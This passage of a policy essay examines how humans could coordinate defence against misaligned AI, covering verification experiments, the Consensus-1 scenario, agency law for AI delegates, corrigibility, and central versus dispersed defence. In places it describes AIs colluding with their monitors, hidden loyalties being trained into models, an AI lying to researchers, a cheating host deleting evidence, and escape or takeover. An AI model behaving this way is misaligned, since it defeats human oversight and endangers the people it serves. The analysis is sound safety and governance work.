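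The last study used 20 of the runs to compare ways of hosting the town. The researchers divided the agents among three organisations. In half of these runs, organisation C operated a central system that blocked crimes and judged complaints. In the other half, there was no host, so agents signed every action, and an action took effect only if the other two organisations' computers both accepted it as valid.

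| System | Crimes | False accusations upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Central host, honest | 0 | None made |
| Central host, cheating | 71 | 55 of 55 |
| Shared record, C honest | 0 | None made |
| Shared record, C cheating | 0 | 0 of 55 |

When C cheated as host, it let its own agents commit crimes, deleted the evidence and rejected all 42 complaints about them. The other organisations' agents did little to protect themselves beyond filing more complaints, and none proposed expelling an agent of C. A state probably shouldn't count on its delegate to notice that a host is dishonest.

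The shared record's perfect score is less impressive than it looks. Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that it followed from the design, since C's computer had no say over C's own actions. The agents also could not attack the protocol. Every agent ran on the same Grok model, and one agent, whose instructions encouraged conflict, committed all 71 crimes. All three researchers helped design the technology they tested, so they have a stake in its success, though they published their code and reported every run.

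Records also need enforcement. In the first study, signing every action without blocking any left the town about as violent as before. The rule that stopped C also gives each organisation a veto over the others. A hostile state might use its veto to block legitimate actions, although C never did.

### What the tools can't see

Cryptography can prove that someone did a calculation correctly, but not that the data were true. A state could prove that none of its listed data centres had trained a dangerous model while leaving another off the list, much as Iraq hid its nuclear weapons programme. Rivals would still need people to visit buildings, trace chip sales and look for unexplained power use. Tamper-evident chips, which show whether anyone has altered them, would make those visits more useful.

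### An AI that enforces a treaty

States could also build an AI together and put it in charge of enforcement. In AI 2027, a scenario Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, the United States and China create Consensus-1, an AI whose overriding aim is to uphold their treaty, whatever anyone orders it to do later. If this worked, it would solve the commitment problem, because even a state that grew stronger couldn't break its promise.

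It would also make any mistake very hard to undo. In the scenario's darker ending, both national AIs that negotiate the treaty are misaligned. The governments believe they have secured peace, but Consensus-1 serves a bargain between the AIs. Earlier in the story, researchers discover that an AI has lied to them about research that could have exposed its misalignment. Such an AI would also mislead governments that relied on it to check the design of Consensus-1.

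If many agreements rely on the same verifier, they can all fail at once. Suppose fifty agreements each depend on a separate verifier with a 2% chance of being compromised. On average, one agreement fails. If all fifty share one such verifier, the average is the same, but there is a 2% chance that every agreement fails. States could reduce this risk by having several verifiers from different developers check the same facts, as long as the verifiers don't share a flaw or collude.

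Even a faithful enforcer can uphold an unequal deal. A reader of *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, a later scenario from the same team, describes a Consensus-1 that limits two AIs to 25% and 50% of the resources in space, leaving a quarter for humans. The team's recommendation, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is more cautious. According to Rodriguez and Cox, it calls for the US and China to verify a slowdown and spend about a decade on alignment while keeping the process reversible.

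### The same tools in the wrong hands

Misaligned AIs could use all of this against humans. Duclaux and colleagues study cooperation between programs mainly because they worry about collusion, for example between an AI and the AI meant to monitor it. Copies of one model already meet most of the identical-program rule, whereas rival states would have to negotiate a common program. The copies would still have to confirm that they were dealing with each other and had compatible instructions.

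Developers can make collusion harder by limiting what AIs learn about each other, but human rivals need their AI delegates to be as transparent as possible. A policy that does both would have to separate delegates from the AIs that watch them, and a misaligned delegate may look just like an aligned one.

Trusted hardware poses a similar problem. It hides a computation even from the company that owns the computer, so AIs could use it to plot in secret, and the big cloud companies already rent it out. Humans still control the factories and the keys that make attestation work, though. Cloud companies could refuse to run any sealed program that wasn't on an approved list, but rival states would have to agree on who approves the programs.

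## How far can an AI delegate bind the people it serves?

Sealed hardware and shared code can show that an AI delegate will keep to a deal, but the deal is worth little if the firm or state behind the delegate can disown it. The same problem arises with human agents, and courts have rules for when an agent's promise binds the principal.

### Actual and apparent authority

In the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, agency begins when a principal and an agent agree that the agent will act for the principal and under the principal's control. The agent has actual authority if it reasonably believes that the principal wants it to act, based on what the principal has said or done. Apparent authority depends on what the other party reasonably believes, as Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) explains. A principal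 who leads a seller to think that an agent can sign a contract is bound by that contract, even if the agent broke private instructions by signing it.

Suppose a firm tells its delegate to spend at most $10 million on chips, and the delegate agrees to pay $15 million. If courts treated the delegate like a human agent, the result would depend on what the firm had done:

| What happened | Must the firm pay? |
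|---|---|
| The firm had raised the limit to $15 million | Yes, because the delegate had actual authority |
| The firm had told the seller that the delegate could agree to any price | Yes, because the delegate had apparent authority |
| Only the delegate had claimed to have no limit | No |
| The firm learned of the deal and knowingly kept the chips | Probably, because it accepted the benefits |

The third row follows the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *4.6 Apparent Agency*, under which an agent can never create apparent authority by its own acts alone. The fourth is ratification, a doctrine that Frankfurt Kurnit expects, in *Agentic AI Part II*, to matter for AI agents too. A user can also unintentionally widen an agent's actual authority by repeatedly letting it do something.

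American law has not so far treated software as an agent in this sense. The Restatement describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, though only "at present". In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt therefore uses agency law mainly to identify what can go wrong. For example, a user might tell an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months, leaving open which products it may sell and how it may market them. A human agent sometimes has a duty to ask for clarification, and Kolt suggests training AI agents to be unsure what their principals want so that they ask more often. However, a delegate that keeps asking saves its principal less time.

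Kolt also doubts that fines or social disapproval would work on an AI agent. A human agent owes a duty of loyalty to its principal and can be sued for breaching it. An AI agent cannot owe duties, so *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that the law must place the duty of loyalty on someone else, such as the company that deploys the agent.

### Contracts that no human has read

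Under section 14 of the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, two programs can already make a contract for the people who use them, even if no human knew what the programs were doing or looked at the terms. Every state except New York has adopted the Act, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

The UN's trade law commission (UNCITRAL) adopted the *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2025) in 2024 as a template for national laws. It lets the parties agree on how to decide who a system's actions are attributed to. If they haven't agreed, an action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose, and a surprising result alone does not change this.

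An optional article protects users from some unexpected actions by their delegates. Suppose a delegate that should rent out chips for $2 an hour offers them for 2 cents. The customer can't rely on the offer if the owner couldn't reasonably have expected it and the customer knew, or should have known, that it was a mistake. An offer of $1.80 would probably still bind the owner.

If the law treats AI delegates as tools rather than agents, their promises are more dependable. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt cites, notes that a principal isn't liable for acts beyond an agent's actual or apparent authority. Agency law could therefore free users from liability in the very cases where an AI did something nobody had foreseen. If the delegate is a tool, its user bears most of that risk, and the other side has less need to investigate the delegate's instructions.

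Courts have mostly refused to let companies blame their software. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, as Blycha, Myint and colleagues note in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). A California statute seems to rule out AI autonomy as an excuse, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States Legal Accountability for AI Agents* (2026).

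In August 2026, a US appeals court considered a case about an AI assistant that shopped on Amazon for its users against Amazon's wishes. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that the court called the assistant a tool and held that the user, not the assistant's developer Perplexity, was accessing the site. But the case was about an anti-hacking law, and the court wrote that it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI".

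Responsibility is less clear when nobody asked for what the AI did. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks, including the one on Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

### Two assemblies and one treaty

These rules govern private contracts, which courts can enforce. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of the scholarship, observes that writers on AI agents have relied heavily on the common law of countries such as Britain and the United States and left out international law.

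Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state consents to a treaty through a person with written authority or an official, such as a head of government, who doesn't need it. An AI delegate could negotiate a treaty, but a human would probably have to sign it. Under the Convention's version of apparent authority, a state that has limited its representative's powers can't use that limit to escape a treaty unless it told the other states about the limit beforehand.

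Many treaties also need approval from a legislature. In 1988, the political scientist Robert Putnam described such negotiations as a two-level game, in which negotiators bargain both with each other and with the people at home who must approve the result.

Suppose states A and B are dividing 100 units, and both delegates could accept any split that gives A between 40 and 60. A's assembly will ratify only if A gets 55 or more, and B's only if A gets 50 or less. No split can pass both assemblies, however skilled the delegates are. The delegates could still reach a deal by adding something that A's assembly values at 5 units or more and that B loses nothing by giving, such as the results of safety tests B has already run.

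Delegates seldom know exactly what their assemblies will accept. Suppose A and B are negotiating a split. A's assembly has a minimum share it will accept, and B's assembly has a maximum share it will let A have. Each limit is equally likely to fall anywhere between 45 and 55 percent, independently of the other. If the delegates settle on 50 percent, each assembly approves half the time, so both approve only a quarter of the time. But a split that both would accept exists half the time. AI delegates that could sound out every legislator beforehand might therefore double the success rate, provided the legislators answered honestly.

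A demanding assembly can strengthen its negotiator. If A's assembly insists on at least 55 and B's would accept anything up to 60, the possible deals shrink from 40–60 to 55–60. Splitting the difference then gives A 57.5 rather than 50. Schelling saw the same advantage in committing to a position, though here the assembly imposes the commitment on the negotiator. If both assemblies make such demands, there may be no deal that both would accept.

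An AI delegate with fixed instructions could try the same tactic, but B knows that A can rewrite those instructions in a minute. Reversing a public vote is slower and more embarrassing, so an assembly's demand is easier to believe. However, in a 1993 collection of case studies that Putnam co-edited, the sociologist Peter Evans concluded that human leaders rarely tried to tie their own hands and that it rarely worked.

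### Promises that outlast a government

Even a ratified promise may not last, because legislatures usually can't bind their successors. A British Parliament can repeal what an earlier one passed. In the United States, a later act of Congress overrides an earlier treaty in domestic courts, although other countries can still hold the United States to the treaty. Many treaties also let members withdraw. For example, a state can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

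A delegate that could make an irrevocable promise would therefore have a power that its own state's legislature normally lacks. Giving it that power would also conflict with the common aim in AI safety research of keeping AI systems corrigible, meaning that humans can correct them or shut them down.

Wei Dai argues in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* that a corrigible AI seemingly can't merge with one that isn't corrigible in the same way. Suppose the AI delegates of states A and B build a successor that gives both states' aims equal weight, and both states hand over their assets to it. If A can still change its own AI and any successor, it can make the successor serve A alone. B foresees this and refuses to merge. A delegate's ordinary promises are also worth little if its principal can rewrite the delegate afterward.

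The words "in the same way" leave open one alternative, which is for A and B to build a successor that obeys only their joint instructions, so that neither could seize it. But if the successor had a fault that favoured B, B could refuse to agree to a correction.

Once misaligned AIs have escaped human control, nobody can overrule the promises they make to each other. If they are still running on a developer's computers, the developer could retrain them before they keep those promises. Keeping AI systems where people can change them therefore also makes alliances between misaligned AIs less dependable.

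Parties can cooperate without merging, and states have kept many treaties they were free to leave. Cooperation is hardest when one side must invest early and depends on the other for years. Suppose B has to spend 30 units to connect its defences to A's, and each year of connection is worth 12 units to B. If A has an even chance of pulling out after each year, the connection lasts two years on average and brings B only 24 units, so B refuses.

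An irrevocable promise from A's delegate would persuade B, but A would have to keep it even if the delegate had misunderstood its instructions or turned out to be misaligned. If people can revoke a delegate's authority, they can correct its mistakes, but others have less reason to rely on its promises.

### Between revocable and irrevocable

A's promise only has to last until B recovers its investment. Three guaranteed years would bring B 36 units, enough to justify investing, and A could leave afterwards. Something must still hold A to the promise for those three years.

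A bond could do this by making it expensive, but not impossible, to leave. Suppose A's departure would cost B 10 units, and A deposits 10 units that go to B if A leaves. A will stay if it would gain only 8 by leaving, but it can still leave if the agreement turns out to be a disastrous mistake that would cost it 40. B loses nothing either way. However, if A's departure would also cost nine other states 10 units each, the bond is far too small to stop an AI coalition from bribing A to leave.

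Somebody also has to hold the bond. After the United States and Iran ended a hostage crisis in 1981, they used Algeria as an intermediary and put $1 billion of Iran's money into an account at a Dutch bank to pay American claims. Iran agreed to top up the account whenever it fell below $500 million. A similar arrangement could hold money or chips for a defence pact, as long as every member trusted the host country.

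States and firms can also cap what a delegate may commit. The cap has to cover total commitments, because a delegate that may spend $1 million per deal could commit $1 billion in a thousand deals before anyone checked. A secret cap may not protect the principal, for the same reasons that the law recognizes apparent authority, but if the principal publishes the cap, the other side learns how much it can ask for. A firm could combine the two by publishing a legal limit of $20 million and privately telling its delegate to stop at $12 million. A disobedient delegate could then cost it at most $8 million more than it meant to spend.

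Withdrawing a delegate's authority causes a similar problem, because partners who don't know about the withdrawal may still rely on the delegate. Blycha and colleagues point out that current technical protocols can show that an agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose an independent registry that would tie each agent to a responsible person or organisation, and a legal kill switch to end the agent's authority.

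Cooling-off periods would let people review a deal before it became final. They work better for purchases than for emergencies, because a threat that doubles every six days would grow about fivefold during a two-week wait. Either side could also use the wait to look for a better offer, and an AI coalition would know when to make one.

Governments can avoid some of this delay by applying a treaty provisionally, as they did with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. Under a defence pact, delegates could start sharing warnings at once, while the transfer of chips waited for the assemblies' approval.

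Assemblies could also approve a range before talks begin. In the example with limits of 55 and 50, everyone would learn immediately that no deal was possible. But if A's assembly publicly set a minimum of 45, B's delegate would know how little it could offer. The assemblies could instead give their limits to a sealed program that reported only whether a deal was possible.

Ratifying the deal in stages would limit the damage from a broken promise. If two states each put 50 units at risk at once, a cheat can take 50. If they risk 5 units at a time, and continue only after the last 5 have been returned, a cheat can take only 5 and loses the rest of the partnership. Cheating becomes tempting again in the final round, when there is no more cooperation to lose, so a bond would be most useful then.

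### Loyal delegates in conflict

Delegates with all the authority they need can still serve their principals badly. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, give the example of two self-driving cars that can each take a motorway or a beach road. A car alone on its road gets 6 units on the motorway or 2 on the beach road. If both take the same road, congestion reduces what each gets by 3 units on the motorway or 2 on the beach road.

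Suppose each car's goals exactly match its passenger's. Each passenger does better on the motorway whichever road the other takes, so both cars take it and each passenger gets 3 units, 6 in total. If one car had taken the beach road, the total would have been 8. The passenger on the empty motorway could have given the other 2 units, leaving both with 4, but the cars would have needed a way to make and enforce that deal.

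Sourbut and colleagues proved that the loss can be almost as large as the difference between the best and worst possible results, even when every agent is perfectly aligned and competent. Perfect cooperation between agents doesn't guarantee the best total for their principals either, because the agents may give one principal's interests too much weight. In simulations of small random games, principals did better as their agents became more aligned and more capable, both individually and as a group. The model assumes that principals delegate completely and never act themselves, so it doesn't show how much a right to revoke the delegation would help or hurt.

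Stefan Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (2021) that bargaining between aligned systems could fail catastrophically. He thinks developers can't safely leave this problem to the systems, and that developers are better placed to solve it than later, more far-sighted systems.

One reason to agree is that delegates may have incompatible ideas of fairness. Suppose A and B share a project that earns 100 units, and A provides 70% of the chips. A's developer trained its delegate to divide gains in proportion to contributions, so it demands 70. B's developer trained its delegate to split them equally, so it demands 50. If both delegates punish unfair offers, each will treat the other's demand as cheating, although neither developer wanted a fight. But a delegate that gave up its rule when challenged would be easy to exploit.

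This argument is much stronger for systems that nobody can overrule. If people can still correct their delegates, they can call off a fight if they notice it in time. Corrigibility, which makes a delegate a poor partner in a merger, is therefore useful for stopping conflict.

Torges suggests that developers could build either one joint system, which seems better for the world, or separate compatible systems, which developers have some weak reasons to prefer. Compatibility might require only a rule for clashes, such as meeting halfway, which would give A 60 units and B 40. But each developer would then gain by training its delegates to start from a more extreme idea of fairness, so developers would also have to agree on which starting positions to allow.

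## Should humanity's defence be put under one authority?

If human groups handed command of their defence to one authority, they would avoid much of the harm that division causes. The authority could be a world body, an alliance with a single commander, or one AI project that all the members paid for. Members would pay a tax instead of deciding how much to give, so none could free ride. A commander could shut down a data centre without waiting for 195 governments to agree. The authority could also take full advantage of its size.

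The same authority would be worth stealing, and it might fail all at once.

### A world that needs policing

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb out of glass, metal and a battery. Even if governments closed physics departments and confiscated glass, many cities would still burn, because somebody would always be willing to use the bomb. Bostrom hypothesises that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups within their borders, and no reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

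Bostrom describes two general remedies. One is policing good enough to stop almost any individual or small group. He imagines everyone wearing cameras and microphones, with AI monitoring the feeds, and calculates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. The other is global governance strong enough to bind states, since a state that watches its own citizens perfectly can still start a war.

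Dangerous AI would fit the vulnerable world hypothesis if it became cheap to build, because one unsupervised laboratory could then cause a disaster despite everyone else's precautions. As long as it needs large data centres, though, an authority could monitor chips and power lines without making everyone wear a surveillance device.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. He says almost nothing about the downsides of his remedies because he thinks they are already well known. He suggests that it might be prudent to begin with partial fixes in the most dangerous fields, which is a much smaller step than putting humanity's whole defence under one authority.

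### Does AI weaken Hayek's argument?

In 1945, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners could never run an economy well, because the knowledge they need is scattered among millions of people and much of it is hard to put into words. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens this argument because it can turn local know-how into data that a headquarters can use, and lets the headquarters process far more data.

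Their model has one headquarters and N local managers. Managers put in more effort if they own their equipment, because they could carry on alone if the partnership failed. A headquarters that owns everything can make the parts work together. If the managers are alike, central ownership is better whenever

λ > N/K × (1 + α × (N + 1)/(N − 1))

Here λ is how many times more productive effort becomes under joint direction, K is the number of local operations the headquarters can handle, and α is the share of the value of extra effort that a manager could get working alone.

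Suppose ten states are thinking of pooling their network defences, and α is one half. If the centre can handle only two networks, joint direction has to make effort about eight times as productive before the formula favours centralising. If AI lets it handle all ten, 1.6 times is enough. (The centre may be the better choice below these figures too, since the formula gives a sufficient condition.)

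Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of this shift in American retailing, where the four largest firms' share has risen from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. They also give reasons why some decisions might stay local. One is that people on the spot still do better in rare situations with little data. An attack by united AIs would be an extremely rare situation.

Rival states in a defence pact often refuse to share what they know, a problem that a chain of shops mostly lacks. Hayek described a different obstacle, which was that scattered experts couldn't pass on their knowledge. AI can describe the holes in a country's networks perfectly, but the country still has to decide whether to send that description to a centre that its rival may one day control. In the model, the parties also split the output by a fixed rule, so the headquarters never uses its position to take everything. Brynjolfsson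 and Hitzig themselves warn that centralised economic power can lead to centralised political power.

### Seizing the centre

A commission of the US Congress has called for a Manhattan Project for AI, named after the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research group Forethought, accept that a single project could reduce racing, invest more in safety and guard its models better against theft. They still advise against centralising unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, because a small group could use such a project to seize control of a country.

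Even dictators have needed soldiers, officials and workers, some of whom refuse orders. AI could replace all of them. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could help a coup:

- Leaders could openly make AI systems loyal to themselves, for example in the army.
- An executive could have AI researchers build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of systems, which would then build it into the one after, until a compromised model ran the weapons.
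- A few people could keep the best systems for strategy, hacking and weapons design to themselves.

A single project makes the last two easier. Several projects of similar capability can audit each other's systems and supply the army with competing ones. If one project is far ahead, nobody outside it knows enough to find a hidden loyalty in its systems, and the AI systems carrying out an internal audit may share that loyalty. The lead wouldn't have to last long. The report cites Davidson's forecast of a 40% chance that software improvements alone would bring three years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI takes over AI research.

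Davidson and colleagues think a coup is a serious risk even with several leading companies, so keeping projects separate reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. In a companion analysis of whether there should be just one Western project, Davidson and Hadshar add that merging American companies would end the race between them but might speed up the race with China. The merged project would also be an authority for only one side of that race.

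A central defence can fail without any human plot if the AI that runs it is misaligned. That AI would already command the defence, and it could delete the evidence against its own agents, as the host that cheated in the CoordX experiment could. Using different monitors offers some protection. Three independent monitors that each miss 10% of attacks will all miss a given attack one time in a thousand, while three copies of one monitor will miss it one time in ten.

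A central authority also needs people to obey it. If a third of the world's governments consider it illegitimate, it has to find their data centres and enter them by force, which uses resources meant for fighting the misaligned AIs. Those governments would also be likely to accept any help the AIs offered.

### Spreading the defence out

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, would have households, cities and firms run much of humanity's defence. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he objects to the darker ending of the AI 2027 scenario, in which a misaligned AI kills nearly everyone with engineered diseases. He argues that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers but hardly improves everyone else's defences.

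Buterin's rough guess is that cleaner indoor air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut it by a factor of 18. A disease that each patient would have passed to 15 people would then reach fewer than one on average and die out. He makes similar arguments about software, where developers with good AI could find the flaws before release, and about persuasion, where people could have their own AI warn them of manipulation.

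Buterin calls this approach armouring the sheep, as opposed to hunting down the wolves. A city that cleans its air protects its own people whether or not its neighbours do the same. The protection doesn't have to be complete, because a good chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already has a lot to lose. He worries that having a single leader takes away countermeasures that people might need against the leader itself.

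His defence works only if at least some local security forces are outside the leading AI's control, the AI cannot hack every defence at once, and it does not control information so completely that nobody bothers to defend themselves. He also wants capable AI to be widely available. *Advanced AI possible futures*, a set of scenarios from the European think tank CFG, warns that models anyone can download help to prevent concentrated power but require strong defences against misuse.

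Kokotajlo (2025), who co-wrote the scenario, answered in the forum discussion *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that societies hunt murderers rather than give everyone body armour, because armouring everyone isn't feasible. He holds that the most powerful AI systems at any time have to be aligned, and fears that aligned systems six months behind would lose. Tom Davidson replied that air filters and factories take years to build, so six months may matter little, and that this is a reason to oppose a single project. Another participant, Abram Demski, objected that AI would also produce the defensive technology, and that the best systems could produce poor versions of it if they were all colluding.

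Demski's objection to Buterin's reading of AI 2027 is good, but it is much weaker if people have aligned AI of their own, as they do in this scenario. Kokotajlo's point about the lag still holds, and I don't think anyone knows how long a lag a defender can withstand.

Dispersed defence doesn't eliminate free riding either. A landlord who installs air filters also protects everyone the tenants would have infected, but nobody pays the landlord for that. In the same discussion, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asked why, if defences are supposed to stay ahead, nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged.

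Kokotajlo and Buterin disagree less than this suggests, since both reject the idea that building one dominant AI is the only way forward. Kokotajlo wants governments to regulate AI together, through a body that is a single power only in the sense that the UN Security Council is one. Another participant pointed out that five countries hold vetoes on the Council.

### A rule for deciding

A simple rule compares the two dangers. Humanity should centralise its defence if

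fall in the chance of AI victory × loss from AI victory > chance of usurpation × loss from usurpation

Usurpation means that a person or small group captures the central authority and keeps it. Suppose centralising lowers the chance of an AI victory from 20% to 10%, and count an AI victory as a loss of 100 and usurpation as a loss of 50. Centralising then reduces the expected loss from an AI victory by 10. If the chance of usurpation is 15%, the expected loss from usurpation is 7.5, so the central authority is worth having. At 25%, that loss is 12.5, so it isn't. The break-even chance is 20%.

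The break-even point moves a lot with the other inputs:

| Fall in the chance of AI victory | Usurpation a quarter as bad | Half as bad | Nine-tenths as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| 10 percentage points | 40% | 20% | 11% |
| 15 percentage points | 60% | 30% | 17% |

None of these numbers comes from data. How much unity lowers the AI's chances depends on how quickly the cost of effort rises. In the earlier contests between ten groups and one AI, uniting the groups raised the humans' chance of winning by 41 percentage points when costs were linear, but by only 14 when costs grew with the cube of effort.

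The chance of AI victory must also include the chance that the central authority's own AI takes over. Suppose the central authority cuts the danger from outside AI to 5%, but its own AI has an independent 8% chance of being misaligned and taking over. The total chance of AI victory is then about 12.6%, only 7.4 points below the original 20%, and a 15% risk of usurpation is just enough to make central authority the worse choice.

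A coup can also happen in a divided world, so the rule should count only the risk that a central authority adds. If the chance of a coup is 25% with a central authority and 10% without one, the added risk is 15 percentage points, and the authority looks worthwhile again.

People also disagree about the losses. A human tyrant would presumably keep some people alive and might want some of what they want. But Davidson and colleagues think the leaders of a coup could use AI to stay in power indefinitely, so waiting for the tyrant to die may not work. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a forum version of the report, says that anyone who stages a coup with AI has to trust it and can't easily use other people to control it, which would make it very easy for a misaligned system to take power. If one usurpation in five ended with the AI in power, the average loss would rise from 50 to 60, and the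 break-even chance would fall from 20% to about 17%.

States would also assess the risk of usurpation differently because they care who is in charge, so two states could apply the rule correctly and reach opposite answers. If the centre were in Washington, the American government might see a small risk of usurpation, while the Chinese government might consider the centre a usurpation from the first day. The same fear of a rival taking charge makes states unwilling to enter a lottery an enemy could win.

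The rule also treats the choice as final. A divided world can still centralise later if it has time, whereas anyone who has captured a central authority won't agree to break it up. This difference favours waiting to centralise while the AI side is small and growing slowly. It is a poor reason to delay preparations, since an authority that governments improvise during an attack would have the fewest safeguards.

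### Between one centre and none

Most of the practical proposals centralise only part of the defence, or share control of it. Each removes a different coordination cost:

| Design | Cost it removes | Danger it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Federation with narrow powers | Free riding, and haggling over every response | The centre's powers may grow |
| Split keys | Waiting for everyone's consent | Key-holders may collude or share a flaw |
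| Sunset clause | Haggling over permanent terms | The centre may refuse to step down |
| Rivals that inspect each other | Doubt about what others are building | Hidden projects and unsettled disputes |
| Mutual deterrence | Negotiating a treaty | Racing, false alarms and war |

A federation could collect money for the common defence, order dangerous AI systems to be isolated, and leave everything else to its members. The early United States shows why the power to collect matters. Under the Articles of Confederation, Congress could only ask the states for money, and they often didn't pay. The Constitution of 1789 let Congress tax people directly. Federal powers then grew far beyond what the first states had agreed to, and a state joining a defence federation would fear the same. Powers over AI would be especially hard to keep narrow, because almost every firm and army will use AI.

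With split keys, the central system obeys an order only if enough members have signed it. Suppose five states hold keys, and each has an independent 10% chance of being corrupt. If any three can give an order, the chance that corrupt states could give one on their own is about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single commander. The chance that they could block a necessary order is also about 0.9%. If all five had to sign, misuse would be almost impossible, but there would be a 41% chance that a corrupt state could block a necessary order.

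These figures depend on the key-holders being independent. If all five governments take advice from copies of one misaligned model, the chance of misuse is the same as with the single commander. Davidson and colleagues suggest that bigger changes of aim for military AI should need more people's approval, and that a court could veto unlawful orders. Under this system, a small reversible step, such as cutting off one data centre for an hour, could need only one key.

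A sunset clause ends the centre's authority on a fixed date unless the members renew it. If a centre has a 2% chance of being captured each year, the chance is 45% over thirty years and 6% over three. States may also accept terms for three years that they would never accept permanently. The Roman Republic appointed dictators for emergencies, usually for no more than six months, and for centuries they stepped down. Then Sulla took the office without a time limit, and Caesar had himself made dictator for life. Both had armies that were loyal to them personally, and an AI workforce could be even more loyal. A fixed date also lets the AI side plan when to attack, or stay inactive until the date passes so that members see no reason to renew.

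A sunset clause works better if someone other than the centre can enforce it. For example, members could keep the keys needed to run the centre's chips, so that its computers stop when the mandate ends. People running emergency projects tend to find new reasons to continue them. Bostrom recounts that many Manhattan Project scientists had justified their work by the danger that Germany would get the bomb first, but carried on after Germany was defeated. By the time they campaigned for international control, the decision was no longer theirs to make.

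The most detailed plan for mutual inspection is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China verify each other's slowdown. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the data centres that train the most advanced models would publish their methods, and several companies in several countries would reach similar abilities. If the deal broke down, each side could use kill switches to destroy computing power the other had added since the deal began.

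Inspection requires the two governments to know where the chips are. *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that they could track down 98.5% of existing chips. If there were 20 million, they would miss 300,000, enough for a large secret project. The plan also gives up some secrecy to gain trust by publishing research, which helps anyone who wants to build dangerous AI outside the deal.

Even if inspectors find a disputed project, countries may not agree on what to do about it. In the scenario, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 with AI that learns on the job, and the world argues over whether to allow it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling such arguments short of countries destroying each other's computers. A court or standing panel could fill that gap, but enforcing its rulings would bring back some of the central authority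 the plan was meant to avoid.

Mutual deterrence needs no agreement. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that any state bidding for AI dominance could expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or, if that failed, by bombing its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The threat of sabotage might stop one state from setting up an authority that rules the others, and might slow the most reckless projects.

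Deterrence is much less effective against AI systems that have already escaped, because they may have no single data centre to threaten and no state responsible for them. It also depends on states judging each other's projects correctly. An AI coalition that could fake the signs of a secret Chinese or American project might trick humans into bombing the computers running their own aligned AI.
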